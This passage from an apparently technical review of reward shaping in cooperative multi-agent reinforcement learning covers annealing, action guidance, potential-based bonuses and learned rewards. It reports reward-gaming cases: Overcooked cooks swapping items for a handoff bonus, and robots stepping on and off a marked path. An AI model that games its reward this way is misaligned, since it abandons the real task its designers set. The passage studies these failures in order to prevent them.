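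Sibling Rivalry can also ignore the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt succeeded, so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat it. PPO with Sibling Rivalry solved the maze in all five runs. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry also learned the pixel and *Minecraft* tasks, where learning from both attempts worked best. A method that learns from sparse rewards by relabelling failed attempts solved the maze in only one of five runs, though it learned the pixel task quickly.

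A potential-based version of the distance bonus would have removed the reward for staying in the dead end. The potential returns to zero when the episode ends, so every failed attempt gets the same total wherever it finishes. An agent might still head for the dead end at first, because each step towards the goal earns an immediate bonus.

Distance bonuses are still in use. CoopPush, the 2026 boulder-pushing environment, offers one, and three of Powell and colleagues' six weights are for distance bonuses. A team that has to push a boulder around an obstacle could run into the same problem, but neither paper reports that this happened.

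### Collecting the bonus without doing the task

Papers on cooperative learning warn about badly chosen bonuses more often than they document failures. Schäfer and colleagues' EMAX paper says that designers must balance exploration bonuses carefully for each task, but cites earlier work for this and gives no case of its own. Song and colleagues' example of individual rewards that discourage cooperation is a calculation on two short routes and does not report how trained robots behaved. The familiar stories of the circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot are about single learners or individual players.

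Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, observed such a failure in a team. They trained three cooks in Overcooked with the usual bonuses for potting onions and picking up soup. In a second set of runs, they added a bonus for handoffs, in which one cook puts an item down and another picks it up soon after. Handoffs are useful in these kitchens, so the bonus looks sensible. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over 12 runs.

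| Kitchen | Without handoff bonus | With handoff bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 |

In some runs, the cooks passed items back and forth to collect the bonus and made no progress with the soup, while in others they largely ignored the bonus. The Pipeline figures are roughly what we would expect if half the runs were at zero and half at 96, so the bonus may have ruined some teams and barely affected the rest.

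The paper doesn't give the size of the bonus, so it is unclear whether swapping items was the best policy or only an easy one to find. Two cooks can complete a handoff every two steps, or 200 in a 400-step episode, so a bonus of only 0.53 per handoff would earn them as much as the average Pipeline team earned without the bonus.

A potential-based bonus would have removed the incentive to swap. The designer could give each onion a potential that rises as it gets closer to a pot. Passing an onion forward would then earn a bonus, and passing it back would lose about the same amount.

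Sheng and Paleja's alternative rewards a cook when its action makes a teammate more likely to do something consequential within the next four steps. This raised the average return to 155.5 in Pipeline and 195.6 in Asymmetric Advantages. The reward is not potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but it doesn't reward one fixed event that the cooks can repeat.

A later stage of their method has a loophole like the one in the bicycle reward. This stage compares the team's recent behaviour with that of previously trained teams and gives a bonus when it becomes more like that of the better ones. It gives no penalty when the behaviour becomes less like theirs, so a team could collect the bonus repeatedly by getting worse and then better again. If the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose and fell by 0.1 every 20 steps, the team would collect about 5 per episode,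 a quarter of the reward for one soup. Sheng and Paleja do not report any team doing this, and a bonus of that size would probably earn a team less than cooking.

Sometimes one agent earns bonuses while the team fails. In the Forced Coordination runs described earlier, some teams apparently never served a soup, but the cook beside the pots kept its bonuses for the onions. With a potential-based bonus, the cook would have lost those gains at the end of the episode, but the team would still have had to discover how to finish the soup.

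## How can the bonus be withdrawn, and how does one check that it has left no distortion?

Agents need a bonus only while they are learning, so a designer can reduce it to zero before training ends or give it to a separate policy that explores for the main one. Either way, the final policy can end up training on the task reward alone, but the agents may keep habits they formed while receiving the bonus.

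### Annealing

Annealing means reducing the weight of the bonus gradually. At training step k, the learner receives

shaped reward = task reward + η(k) × bonus

where the weight η (eta) falls from 1 to 0. The simplest schedule is a straight line, η(k) = 1 − k/K, which reaches zero at step K and stays there. If K is 10 million, a Boulder-Push team earns 0.1 per push at the start, 0.05 after 5 million steps and nothing after 10 million.

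Annealing is common in Overcooked and similar games. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used it in a kitchen game where each cook sees only a 7×7 window. The two cooks split the reward for every dish they deliver. Each also earns bonuses for its own useful actions, such as washing dishes, and the weight of these bonuses falls towards zero during training.

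When the bonus's weight reaches zero, only the task reward remains, whatever the bonus was. Until then, the bonus can still change the optimal policy. The table applies the 10-million-step schedule to the task in which a team can pull the box back without penalty. The box is one push from the goal, a loop takes two steps, γ is 0.99 and there is no time limit.

| Training steps | Bonus per push | Loop forever | Finish at once |
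|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 4.97 | 1.10 |
| 5 million | 0.05 | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| 7.5 million | 0.025 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| 8 million | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Looping is the best policy for almost 8 million steps. By then the team may hardly try anything else, and it has to relearn that finishing is worthwhile. Lengthening the schedule doesn't help, because looping stays best for the same fraction of it. If the initial bonus were halved, looping would stop being the best policy after about 5.9 million steps.

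Withdrawing the bonus too early can also undo what a team has learned. A Boulder-Push team that has learned the whole task values its first push, three cells from the goal, at about 1.28 with the bonus and 0.98 without it, so it still has good reason to keep pushing. If the team has learned to push but has never reached the goal, the value of pushing falls to zero as the bonus is withdrawn, and the team may go back to wandering. It is therefore safer to start the schedule only once the team completes the task fairly often.

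In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested abrupt withdrawal by training agents on individual rewards alone, then switching to the team reward. In one task, five predators each earned 5 for touching a prey, but the team earned its reward of 20 only if at least two touched the same prey. After the switch, the predators gradually lost their skills and did little better than predators that had never had the individual rewards. In simulated football, however, the team scored more goals after the switch, which came after 20 million of 50 million steps.

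Withdrawing the bonus also can't move a team out of a bad equilibrium. In the earlier game with a heavy box and small ones, a temporary bonus of 0.3 for small boxes raises their payoff from 0.4 to 0.7. An agent then prefers the heavy box only if its partner goes there more than 70% of the time, so more pairs settle on small boxes. Removing the bonus lowers the threshold back to 40%, but by then neither partner in those pairs goes to the heavy box, so neither can gain by switching alone.

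### When a changing bonus keeps the original objective

A potential-based bonus never changes the objective, so a designer can also anneal one of those. According to Bahrpeyma, the weight must then go inside the potential:

bonus = γη(k+1)Φ(s′) − η(k)Φ(s)

Multiplying the whole bonus by the current weight gives a different result from the formula above. Suppose a team reaches a state with a potential of 0.2 at full weight, the weight drops to 0.5, and the episode ends. Ignoring discounting, the formula subtracts the full 0.2 at the last step. The multiplied bonus subtracts only 0.1, so the team keeps the other 0.1.

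This mistake hardly matters when the weight falls slowly. If the weight falls to zero over 10 million steps, a 50-step episode lowers it by 0.000005, so the team keeps about a millionth of a point. If the program changes the weight only between episodes, the team keeps nothing. The mistake matters when the weight changes in large jumps within an episode.

Bahrpeyma combines this rule with three other conditions. The task reward must stay in place, with the bonus added to it. The final potential must be zero, as usual. Each potential must use only information available at the time of the step.

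An ordinary bonus doesn't meet these conditions, even if its weight falls to zero. It can still have a weaker guarantee, that learning eventually recovers the original optimal policy, but this requires a proof for the specific learning algorithm. No method in Bahrpeyma's review with a preset schedule for an added bonus has either guarantee.

Withdrawing the bonus is also harder because many algorithms keep past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the buffer holds the last million steps with their shaped rewards, the agents keep learning from bonuses for a million steps after the weight reaches zero. The simplest remedy is to store the task reward and the bonus separately and apply the current weight each time the algorithm reuses a step.

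That remedy creates a problem, because the same step then carries a different reward each time the learner returns to it. Bahrpeyma points out that every way of storing a changing potential-based bonus has some drawback. A program can keep the potentials it used at the time, which preserves the original rewards but mixes old bonuses with new ones. It can recalculate both potentials, which gives a currently valid bonus but changes the learner's target at every revision. Recalculating only one of them is wrong, since the terms no longer cancel.

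### Action guidance

A designer can also train the final policy on the task reward alone, using the same experience as a second policy that learns from the shaped reward and finds the first successes.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, tested this in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds units and attacks an opponent. A single learner commands all of a player's units, so the experiment is not a test of several agents learning together. The method trains a main policy on the task reward and an auxiliary policy on the shaped reward:

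1. At each step, the auxiliary policy chooses the action with probability ε, and otherwise the main policy does. At first, ε is 0.95.
2. Both policies learn from what happens, each from its own reward.
3. The update corrects for the fact that another policy may have chosen the action. If the auxiliary policy chooses an action 80% of the time and the main policy would choose it 20% of the time, the action counts for a quarter as much in the main policy's update.
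4. After a while, ε falls in a straight line to zero, so that the main policy chooses every action.

The short schedule kept ε at 0.95 for 800,000 steps and reduced it to zero over the next million. The long schedule kept it at 0.95 for 2 million steps and reduced it to zero over the next 7 million. Some runs also skipped any update in which the policy had received no reward. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the task reward over ten runs. The first task gives a reward of 1 for each combat unit, and the second gives 1 for beating a mostly random opponent, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

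| Training | Build combat units | Beat the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Guidance, short schedule | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Guidance, short, skipping | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Guidance, long schedule | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, long, skipping | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |

In the building task, the shaped reward gave 1 for gathering a resource, 1 for bringing it back and 7 for building a combat unit. Agents trained on it gathered every resource on the map before they built any combat units. With the short schedule and skipping, the main policy built about as many combat units as the shaped policy but started much earlier. In typical games, the main policy had three by time step 890, while the shaped policy took until 1,410.

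With the long schedule and skipping, however, the main policy also gathered everything first, although it had never been rewarded for gathering. It had evidently learned this from the auxiliary policy's games. A bonus can therefore influence a policy even when it is not part of that policy's reward. But the short schedule failed completely against the opponent, where the long one did best, so a designer may have to accept some of this behavior for the policy to find the reward at all.

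The second task also had a badly balanced bonus. The shaped reward gave 5 for winning and 7 for each combat unit, so one more unit added more reward than winning did. In a typical game, the shaped policy built up its base and army but still hadn't won by time step 6,000, while a guided policy was about to win at time step 440.

Action guidance does not guarantee that the main policy reaches the optimum, even with the exact correction. The exact correction makes the main policy's updates point, on average, in the direction that improves its task return, but the updates vary too much to be practical. Huang and Ontañón therefore limited the size of the correction, which makes learning steadier but removes the guarantee about the updates' average direction.

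### Two policies for every agent

Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed a version for teams called IRAT. Each agent has an individual policy, which learns from a dense reward for the agent's own actions, and a team policy, which learns from the sparse team reward. Only the individual policies choose actions during training. The team policies learn from the resulting experience, again with a correction because a different policy chose the actions. When training is finished, the team policies replace the individual ones.

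IRAT also limits how far the two policies diverge. Suppose an agent's individual policy pushes a box 60% of the time and its team policy 30%. If a push earns a good individual reward, an ordinary update would make the individual policy push even more, widening the gap, so IRAT uses the smaller of two possible updates. When an update would narrow the gap, it uses the larger. A further term penalises differences between the policies. Early in training, this term mainly draws the team policy towards the individual one. Later, it mainly draws the individual policy towards the team one, so the agents increasingly explore where the team earns rewards.

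In one test, the bonus directly opposed the task. Three agents had to reach a landmark at the same time, but their individual rewards penalised both distance from the landmark and collisions. Each agent was five times the size of the landmark, so they could not succeed without colliding. IRAT earned a much higher team reward than any other method, including one that added the team and individual rewards together.

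In football, with four runs per method, IRAT teams scored six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods took at least 20 million. Teams trained only on goals eventually caught up, so IRAT made learning faster without improving the final result. Teams trained on the sum of both rewards learned quickly too, but ended with fewer goals. These experiments are good evidence that IRAT can cope with a misleading bonus, but they don't establish that it always will.

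### A controller that chooses between policies

Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, use the task reward to learn when to follow the bonus. In their method, MATE, each agent has one policy for the task reward and one for each bonus, which they call an "assistance reward". At every step, a controller selects one of these policies to choose the action. Every policy learns from the resulting experience using its own reward, while the controller learns only from the task reward.

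A Boulder-Push agent might have one policy rewarded for approaching the box and another rewarded for pushing it. The controller could learn to use the first until the agent is in position and then switch to the second. If the pushing policy got stuck in endless loops, the controller would earn no task reward from them, which would give it an incentive to choose another policy. MATE therefore doesn't have to withdraw the bonus, and a bonus policy can remain in use after training if it helps with the task.

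The test was a small StarCraft battle with a reward of 1 for winning and an assistance reward for damage dealt. Agents that maximise damage have no reason to protect themselves, and they won about half the time. Adding the two rewards gave much the same result, and agents rewarded only for winning did not learn a good policy. Only MATE and IRAT consistently won nearly every battle.

Yang, Meyer and de Nijs state that MATE converges to the optimal policy with a suitable algorithm, such as tabular Q-learning, and that it doesn't affect the convergence of the underlying algorithm. So if several agents learn separately with an algorithm that can settle on a poor equilibrium, they can still settle on one with MATE. The tabular result also doesn't apply to the StarCraft agents, which used neural networks.

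### Checking the bonus before training

The most direct check is to solve a small version of the task exactly, with and without the bonus. For two agents and a box on an 8×8 grid, value iteration calculates about 4 million values, one for each joint action in each arrangement, which an ordinary computer can do easily. With four agents the number rises to about 275 billion, so the designer would need a much smaller grid.

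To check for distortion, it is better to calculate the task return of the policy that is optimal for the shaped reward than to compare the two optimal policies action by action. Comparing actions can mislead because several are often equally good. If several policies tie under the shaped reward, the designer should use the one with the lowest task return. For the reversible box, the shaped optimum loops forever and has a task return of 0 instead of 1. The ten-step detour in the earlier example lowers the task return by 0.096.

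The small version must be large enough for the possible failures to occur. For example, the bonus that led to the earlier two-cell loop, in which the agents walk round the box to push it back, would look safe in a grid too small for them to get round the box. The calculation also assumes that the agents can see everything, so it would not detect a bonus that changed which of two hidden places the team searched first.

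If the task is too large to solve, the designer can still check it for loops whose bonuses add up to more than zero. The designer represents each state as a point and each possible step as an arrow labelled with its bonus, then uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to detect any such loop.

Such a loop is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. For example, a nine-step loop that earned 0.1 was worth less than finishing. Potential-based bonuses can also cause false alarms. With a potential of −0.3, a step that leaves the box where it is forms a one-step loop with a bonus of 0.003. Repeating it forever earns a discounted total of 0.3, but finishing earns the same 0.3 in bonuses, so the loop offers no advantage. A search for loops also can't detect detours or partial credit, which change the best policy without any repetition.

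An even simpler test for a bonus that is meant to be potential-based is to check that the discounted bonuses in every complete episode add up to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the agents did. If Boulder-Push teams start with a potential of zero, every total should be zero. If a team has advanced the box two cells when time runs out and its total is 0.12, the program has failed to reset the final potential to zero. A learner that treats the time limit as an interruption should keep that potential, so for that learner the test applies only to episodes that end some other way. A few random episodes are enough to reveal this mistake. The published formula for the task with buttons and doors appears to contain it.

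### Checking the trained agents

During training, the designer should plot the task return separately from the shaped return. In the football experiment, teams trained only on individual rewards for passing, shooting and keeping the ball scored more goals at first, but fewer after about 15 million steps, apparently because they had found a better way to earn those rewards. A plot of the individual rewards alone would not have shown the decline in goals.

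Two rising curves don't prove that the bonus is harmless, since the team might have done better without it. A second team can be trained without the bonus for comparison, but on a hard task that team may learn nothing. Bahrpeyma recommends two further comparisons for bonuses that change during training. The first keeps the bonus fixed, which for annealing means a run at full weight throughout. If this run and the annealed run end with the same task return, annealing made no difference to it. The second uses a deliberately misleading bonus, such as one for pushing the box the wrong way, to see how well the agents recover.

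The designer can also continue training the final policy with the bonus set to zero and some extra random exploration. If the task return rises, the bonus may have been holding the team back, or the team may have needed more training. To tell which, the designer can train a second copy for equally long with the bonus and compare the two.

If the task return stays the same, the policy may be optimal, or the team may be stuck in a poor equilibrium, like the pair at the small boxes. If the return falls, as it did for the predators, the agents have probably forgotten a skill that they can't relearn from a sparse reward. So a rise is much stronger evidence about the bonus than either of these results.

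Swapping partners tests for habits that work only within one team. Yang, Jeong and colleagues pair each trained cook with 12 new partners that were trained with their own bonuses and penalties. The cook plays five episodes with each partner from each of the two starting positions, for a total of 120. The starting positions matter because each cook earned bonuses for its own actions and may have learned only part of the job.

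Agents from separately trained teams often fail together even when their rewards were identical, so a poor score in this test doesn't by itself show that the bonus caused the problem. To isolate the bonus's effect, the designer needs to test mixed pairs whose teams had the same bonus and mixed pairs whose teams had different bonuses. Suppose the original teams score 100, the same-bonus pairs score 60, and the different-bonus pairs score 45. Separate training then accounts for 40 points of the loss, and the difference in bonuses accounts for another 15.

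### Measuring the distance between rewards

Some methods compare two reward functions directly, without training any agents. A potential-based bonus can change the reward at almost every step without changing which policies are best, so subtracting one reward from the other doesn't show whether they favor the same policies. EPIC (Gleave et al., 2020) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2023) therefore remove potential-based differences and differences of scale before comparing the rewards.

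In one version of STARC, a family of measures for comparing reward functions, the designer picks any fixed policy as a reference. For each action in each state, the designer calculates how much the return changes if the agent takes that action once before following the reference policy. A potential-based bonus lowers the return by the state's potential in both cases, so the difference stays the same. The designer makes a list of these differences for each reward function, scales each list to a length of 1, and measures the distance between the two lists, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

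Suppose the reversible box is one or two pushes from the goal and γ = 0.99. The team can push the box forward or pull it back, but a pull does not move it when it is two pushes away. If the reference policy always pushes, every push has a difference of zero, so only the pulls need checking.

| Reward | Pull at two pushes away | Pull at one push away | Distance from task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
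| Task reward | −0.0099 | −0.0199 | 0 |
| With potential-based bonus | −0.0099 | −0.0199 | 0 |
| With 0.1 per forward push | −0.0119 | +0.0771 | 1.91 |

The plain bonus makes it worthwhile to pull the box back when it is one push from the goal, and the distance is close to its maximum. If a pull never moved the box, the same bonus would have a distance of only 0.04 and would leave the optimal policy unchanged, so a distance above zero doesn't prove that a bonus does harm. Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much task return a policy can lose while its shaped return improves, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible task returns.

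This version of STARC requires knowing the rules of the environment. EPIC avoids this requirement by subtracting average rewards over a chosen set of steps, then measuring how closely the two results correlate. Those averages can include impossible steps, such as the box jumping straight to the goal, so the comparison depends partly on rewards that no agent could receive.

Both measures assume a single learner. A team that shares one reward can be treated as a single learner that chooses joint actions, although the list of differences grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has its own bonus, the designer has to fix the partner's policy first, and the distance depends on that choice. In the two-box game, if an agent's partner goes to the heavy box with probability p, that box is worth p − 0.4 more to the agent than a small one. A bonus of 0.1 for attempting the heavy box raises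 this to p − 0.3. When p is 0.6, both figures are positive and the distance is 0. When p is 0.35, the figure is negative without the bonus and positive with it, and the distance is 2.

The distance also cannot predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 experiment, the helpful and misleading potentials were both at a distance of zero from the task reward, but they led to opposite outcomes.

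## Can the bonus be generated automatically?

Most of the bonuses discussed so far require a designer who knows what progress looks like. Programs can also generate bonuses from the agents' own experience, from the task reward, or by prompting a large language model. Several of these methods help agents find joint successes that random exploration misses. But most can change the optimal policy, and some of their guarantees depend on conditions that the experiments do not meet.

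### Rewards for influencing a partner

A bonus that comes from the agent's own experience is called an intrinsic reward. The most common kind rewards novelty. For example, an agent might receive η/√N on its Nth visit to a state, where η sets the size of the bonus, so the bonus shrinks with each visit. This encourages each agent to explore the room, but gives it no particular reason to be where its partner needs it.

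*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* therefore adds a term for the agent's effect on its partner:

agent's reward = task reward + novelty + β × influence

In the simpler of its two methods, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), the influence is

log (chance of the partner's new state given what both agents did / chance of it given only what the partner did)

The program can estimate both chances by counting outcomes during training. Suppose both agents are behind the box and the partner pushes. The partner moves forward only if the agent pushes too. If the agent has pushed in a quarter of such cases, the partner's chance of moving is 1 when the agent pushes and 1/4 on average. Pushing therefore has an influence of log 4, or 1.39.

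| How often the agent has pushed in this position | Influence if it pushes | Influence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The bonus for pushing is largest when joint pushes are rare, which is when the team most needs it. But keeping the partner stuck also counts as influence, so once the agent pushes more than half the time, it earns a larger bonus for not pushing than for pushing. If the published weight for the push-box task (β = 100) is applied as stated, a missed push in the last row would earn 230, nearly a quarter of the 1,000 reward for getting the box to the wall. The trained agents evidently overcame this, since the paper reports that they quickly found the optimal policy.

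The other method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), also considers whether the influence is worth anything to the partner:

influence = partner's novelty + γ × (1 − chance given only the partner / chance given both) × partner's value of the new state

If the agent has pushed a quarter of the time, a joint push earns three quarters of the value of having the box one cell further on, plus the partner's novelty. Influence that doesn't lead to anything valuable earns little. The researchers tested this in a maze where one switch opens three doors, but only one door leads to the reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still rewarded all three doors equally, while EDTI gave larger rewards for the switches for the useful door and learned the task faster.

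In the push-box task, with five runs per method, EITI and EDTI were far more successful than the alternatives. Those alternatives, which included novelty bonuses for each agent and for the whole team, rarely earned any reward.

### A shared goal for exploration

*Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives all agents the same place to explore. Its method, CMAE, keeps one set of policies for exploring and another for doing the task:

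1. The program counts how often each part of the state, such as the box's column or an agent's row, has taken each value.
2. It picks a part, favouring those that the agents have covered unevenly. If the box has been in its starting column 98 times and in each neighbouring column once, its evenness score is 0.10 out of 1. An agent that has wandered everywhere equally scores 1.
3. From a sample of past situations, it chooses the one in which that part has its rarest value. This becomes the shared goal.
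4. The exploring policies receive a bonus for reaching the goal.
5. Later, the program also considers combinations of parts, such as the box's row and column together.

The task policies learn from the same experience but receive only the task reward, and they gradually take over choosing actions. The bonus therefore never enters the final policy's objective, as in action guidance. However, the program ignores any part of the state that has never changed, so it can't choose the box's position until the agents have moved the box once by accident.

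Agents repeat fewer joint actions when they share a goal. Two agents choosing at random take 54 attempts on average to try all 16 of their joint actions. If they always aim together for the joint action they have tried least, they need only 16 attempts.

The paper tested CMAE on the same push-box task, with a reward of 1 at the wall. In the version with six checkpoints, each checkpoint added 0.1 once, for a maximum total reward of 1.6. The table shows average rewards over five runs.

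| Method | Reward only at the wall | With checkpoint bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.00 | 1.58 |
| Q-learning with a novelty bonus | 0.00 | 1.55 |
| CMAE | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| EITI | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EDTI | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With a reward only at the wall, CMAE solved the task within 3 million steps and the other methods did not. EDTI needed 160 million steps to reach an 80% success rate and EITI needed 307 million, compared with 2.26 million for CMAE. Much of that gap may come from the learning algorithms, since CMAE stored its values in a table and reused old experience, while EITI and EDTI used PPO with neural networks. Q-learning with a novelty bonus is the fairer comparison, and it also earned no reward.

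The checkpoint column is good evidence for hand-written bonuses. Plain Q-learning went from no success to almost the maximum when the designers added six rewards of 0.1, each of which the agents could collect only once. A designer who can specify a bonus for moving "closer to the wall" may not need an exploration method.

Simulated StarCraft battles gave a similar result. When the only reward was for winning, CMAE won 48% of battles between two teams of three marines, and the next best method won 12%. With the usual rewards for damaging enemies, all the methods won at least 97%. In a harder battle against five enemies, the methods won 75% to 95% of the time with the damage rewards, and none won without them.

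### Novelty for the whole team

Novelty bonuses can also reward new combinations of positions. An agent soon visits every cell of a small grid, so a bonus based only on its own position runs out. Two agents and a box can be arranged in far more ways, so a bonus for new arrangements lasts much longer. These arrangements include the few in which both agents are behind the box.

Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a bonus on this idea, called JIM. It combines all the agents' observations into one and rewards the whole team with

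max(N(new) − αN(old), 0) × √(2b)

N measures how unfamiliar the combined observation is. One network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. N is the first network's prediction error, which is large for observations unlike those it has trained on. The constant α sets how much of the old observation's novelty the program subtracts. The factor b measures how much the new observation differs from the earlier ones in the same episode.

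In one test, two agents earned 10 per step for standing on two red landmarks, 2 for two blue ones and 1 for two yellow ones. They also earned 0.5 if only one of them stood on blue or yellow, which made it easy to settle for the poorer landmarks. The agents trained with QMIX, a standard algorithm for teams. With no bonus, they nearly always settled on blue. With the JIM bonus, they settled on red in more than half of the 11 runs and on blue in the rest.

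Results were mixed when each agent received a bonus for the novelty of its own observations. Two runs found red, but many ended with only one agent on blue or yellow, which is worse than the usual result with no bonus. In a four-agent game with a similar trap, the agents found the best outcome in 8 of 11 runs with JIM, 2 with no bonus and none with individual novelty. JIM's lead is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 2 and 0 could be chance. Individual novelty worked as well as JIM in a box-pushing task, where a single agent could move the box.

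In *Action-Based Intrinsic Reward Design for Cooperative Behavior Acquisition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Takeuchi and Takadama explain how a novelty bonus might hinder cooperation. Some actions become useful only after agents have practised them together many times. The bonus draws agents away to unfamiliar situations, and it may fade before they learn the value of those actions.

One study added two further bonuses to an existing novelty method. One grows with the average estimated value of the actions all the agents have chosen. The other rewards an agent for choosing an action it currently values below average. In a StarCraft battle with 30 runs per method, the first bonus gave a higher final win rate than novelty alone in 17 runs and a lower one in 11. The second gave a higher rate in 18 and a lower one in 12. If a bonus made no difference, a split at least this uneven would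 still occur about a third of the time. Every method in the test kept the novelty bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether novelty itself did harm.

### Paying the bonus back

JIM's bonus resembles a difference in potential, but it never falls below zero, so it has the same flaw as the reward that sent the bicycle in circles. Suppose a new position has a novelty of 0.5, the old one has 0.1, and α is 0.5. If we ignore the bonus's second factor, the team earns 0.45 for moving to the new position and nothing for going back. A true difference would deduct 0.15 for going back.

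The damage is limited because the novelty fades over the course of training and the second factor shrinks when agents return to the same position within an episode. After n earlier visits, the second factor is roughly √(2/n), so after ten it is about a third of what it was after one. Agents still get a bonus for looping, but it shrinks with each repeat.

A program can remove this incentive by deducting every bonus later in the same episode. If an agent receives F now and loses F/γᵏ after k steps, the two payments add

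F − γᵏ × F/γᵏ = 0

to its return. This works for any bonus, even one that depends on everything the agent has done, as long as the deduction comes before the episode ends. It would also protect the equilibria of a team, as a potential does.

Forbes and colleagues developed this idea in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the 2024 paper that retells the bicycle story. One of their methods deducts all the bonuses at the last step, and another matches each bonus with a later deduction. They tested both on single agents in small grid worlds.

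In long episodes, the final deduction can become too large for most learning algorithms to handle. If an agent earns a bonus of 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the deduction is about 6.5 after 50 steps and about 229,000 after 1,000, although the discounted total is still zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) argues that such corrections are unsuitable for long episodes with hard exploration. Its alternative lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions, as long as the best actions stay the best.

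EITI, EDTI and JIM use none of these corrections, and CMAE doesn't need one.

### A reward learned from rankings

*ARMS* trains a neural network to produce a frequent reward from a rare one. The learned reward replaces the task reward completely. It depends only on an agent's own observation and action, and all agents share the same network.

Training alternates between two phases. The agents first learn from the network's current reward. The program then compares pairs of 16-step segments of their behaviour and adjusts the network so that the segment with the higher task reward also gets the higher learned total, R. For segments A and B, the network's estimate that A is better is

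e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A did earn more, the loss is minus the logarithm of this estimate. With learned totals of 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. If the network widens the gap between the totals to 2, the estimate rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. (The paper prints the formula with the two segments swapped, which would favour the worse one. This is presumably a misprint.)

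The paper also proves that, in an environment with no randomness, the learned reward and the task reward have the same equilibria if they rank every possible course of events in the same order. Each agent's best policies, given fixed policies for the other agents, are also the same under both rewards.

The proof also requires the other agents to choose their actions without randomness, because a random partner makes the environment random. If the partner in the two-box game acts randomly, and the rewards are 1 for a joint heavy push, 0.4 for a small box and 0 for pushing the heavy box alone, the agent should choose the heavy box when its partner goes there more than 40% of the time. A learned reward of 2, 0.4 and 0 ranks these outcomes in the same order but lowers that threshold to 20%.

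The learned rewards also change the equilibria. With the original rewards, both agents choosing the heavy box 40% of the time is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing. With the learned rewards, both would gain by choosing it more often. This shift happens to favour cooperation, but learned rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 would keep the same ranking and raise the threshold from 40% to 80%. The experiments use PPO, which trains agents to choose actions at random with probabilities set by their policies, so the theorem does not cover them.

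The ranking in the experiments was not exact either. The task reward usually arrived every 20 steps, so one in five of the 16-step segments contained no task reward. When it arrived every 30 steps, almost half contained none. In one example from the paper, the learned reward adds up to 0.20 on a short route and 0.22 on a longer one.

### Robots that stepped back and forth

The experiments used 8, 16 or 32 robots on a 20×20 grid with obstacles. Each robot travels to a goal and then receives a new one. A planner marks a path to the goal, and each step onto a marked cell earns a reward of 0.01. The researchers made this reward sparse by giving the accumulated total only once every 20 steps.

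The table compares ARMS with two alternatives, no shaping and a potential based on the distance to the goal. It gives the average total reward at the end of training, over ten runs with independent PPO learners.

| Robots | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

Robots trained with ARMS earned far more reward than those trained with the distance potential, but they hardly ever reached a goal. A team of 16 completed about one journey every two episodes. The robots had learned to step off the marked path and back on, which earned 0.01 every other step. The task reward contained this loop, and agents trained with a network that ranks behaviour by that reward will learn to use it. The researchers also blame a lack of exploration, since the robots kept repeating similar movements and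 gave the network few other kinds of behaviour to learn from.

The researchers then gave random exploration about 15 times as much weight in training. A team of 16 reached about eight goals per 256-step episode, and a team of 32 reached about 30. The paper gives these figures only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether robots with ARMS reached more goals than those with the distance potential. On 50 new maps, teams of 16 had about a third fewer collisions with ARMS than with either alternative. This could mean better coordination, but robots that step back and forth on the spot might also collide less.

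The distance potential was also a weak baseline. It counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores obstacles, which fill 30% of the map. The planner had already computed a route around them, so the designers could have used the remaining length of that route as the potential.

### A separate learned bonus for each agent

All the robots in ARMS share one reward network. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each agent its own and found no benefit. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each learned a bonus from its own observations and added it to its existing reward.

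Over three runs, these agents averaged −24.20, compared with −23.19 for independent learners without the learned bonus. The difference could be due to chance. Agents trained with information about the whole team scored 1.92, and Akella concludes that cooperation needs such centralised training.

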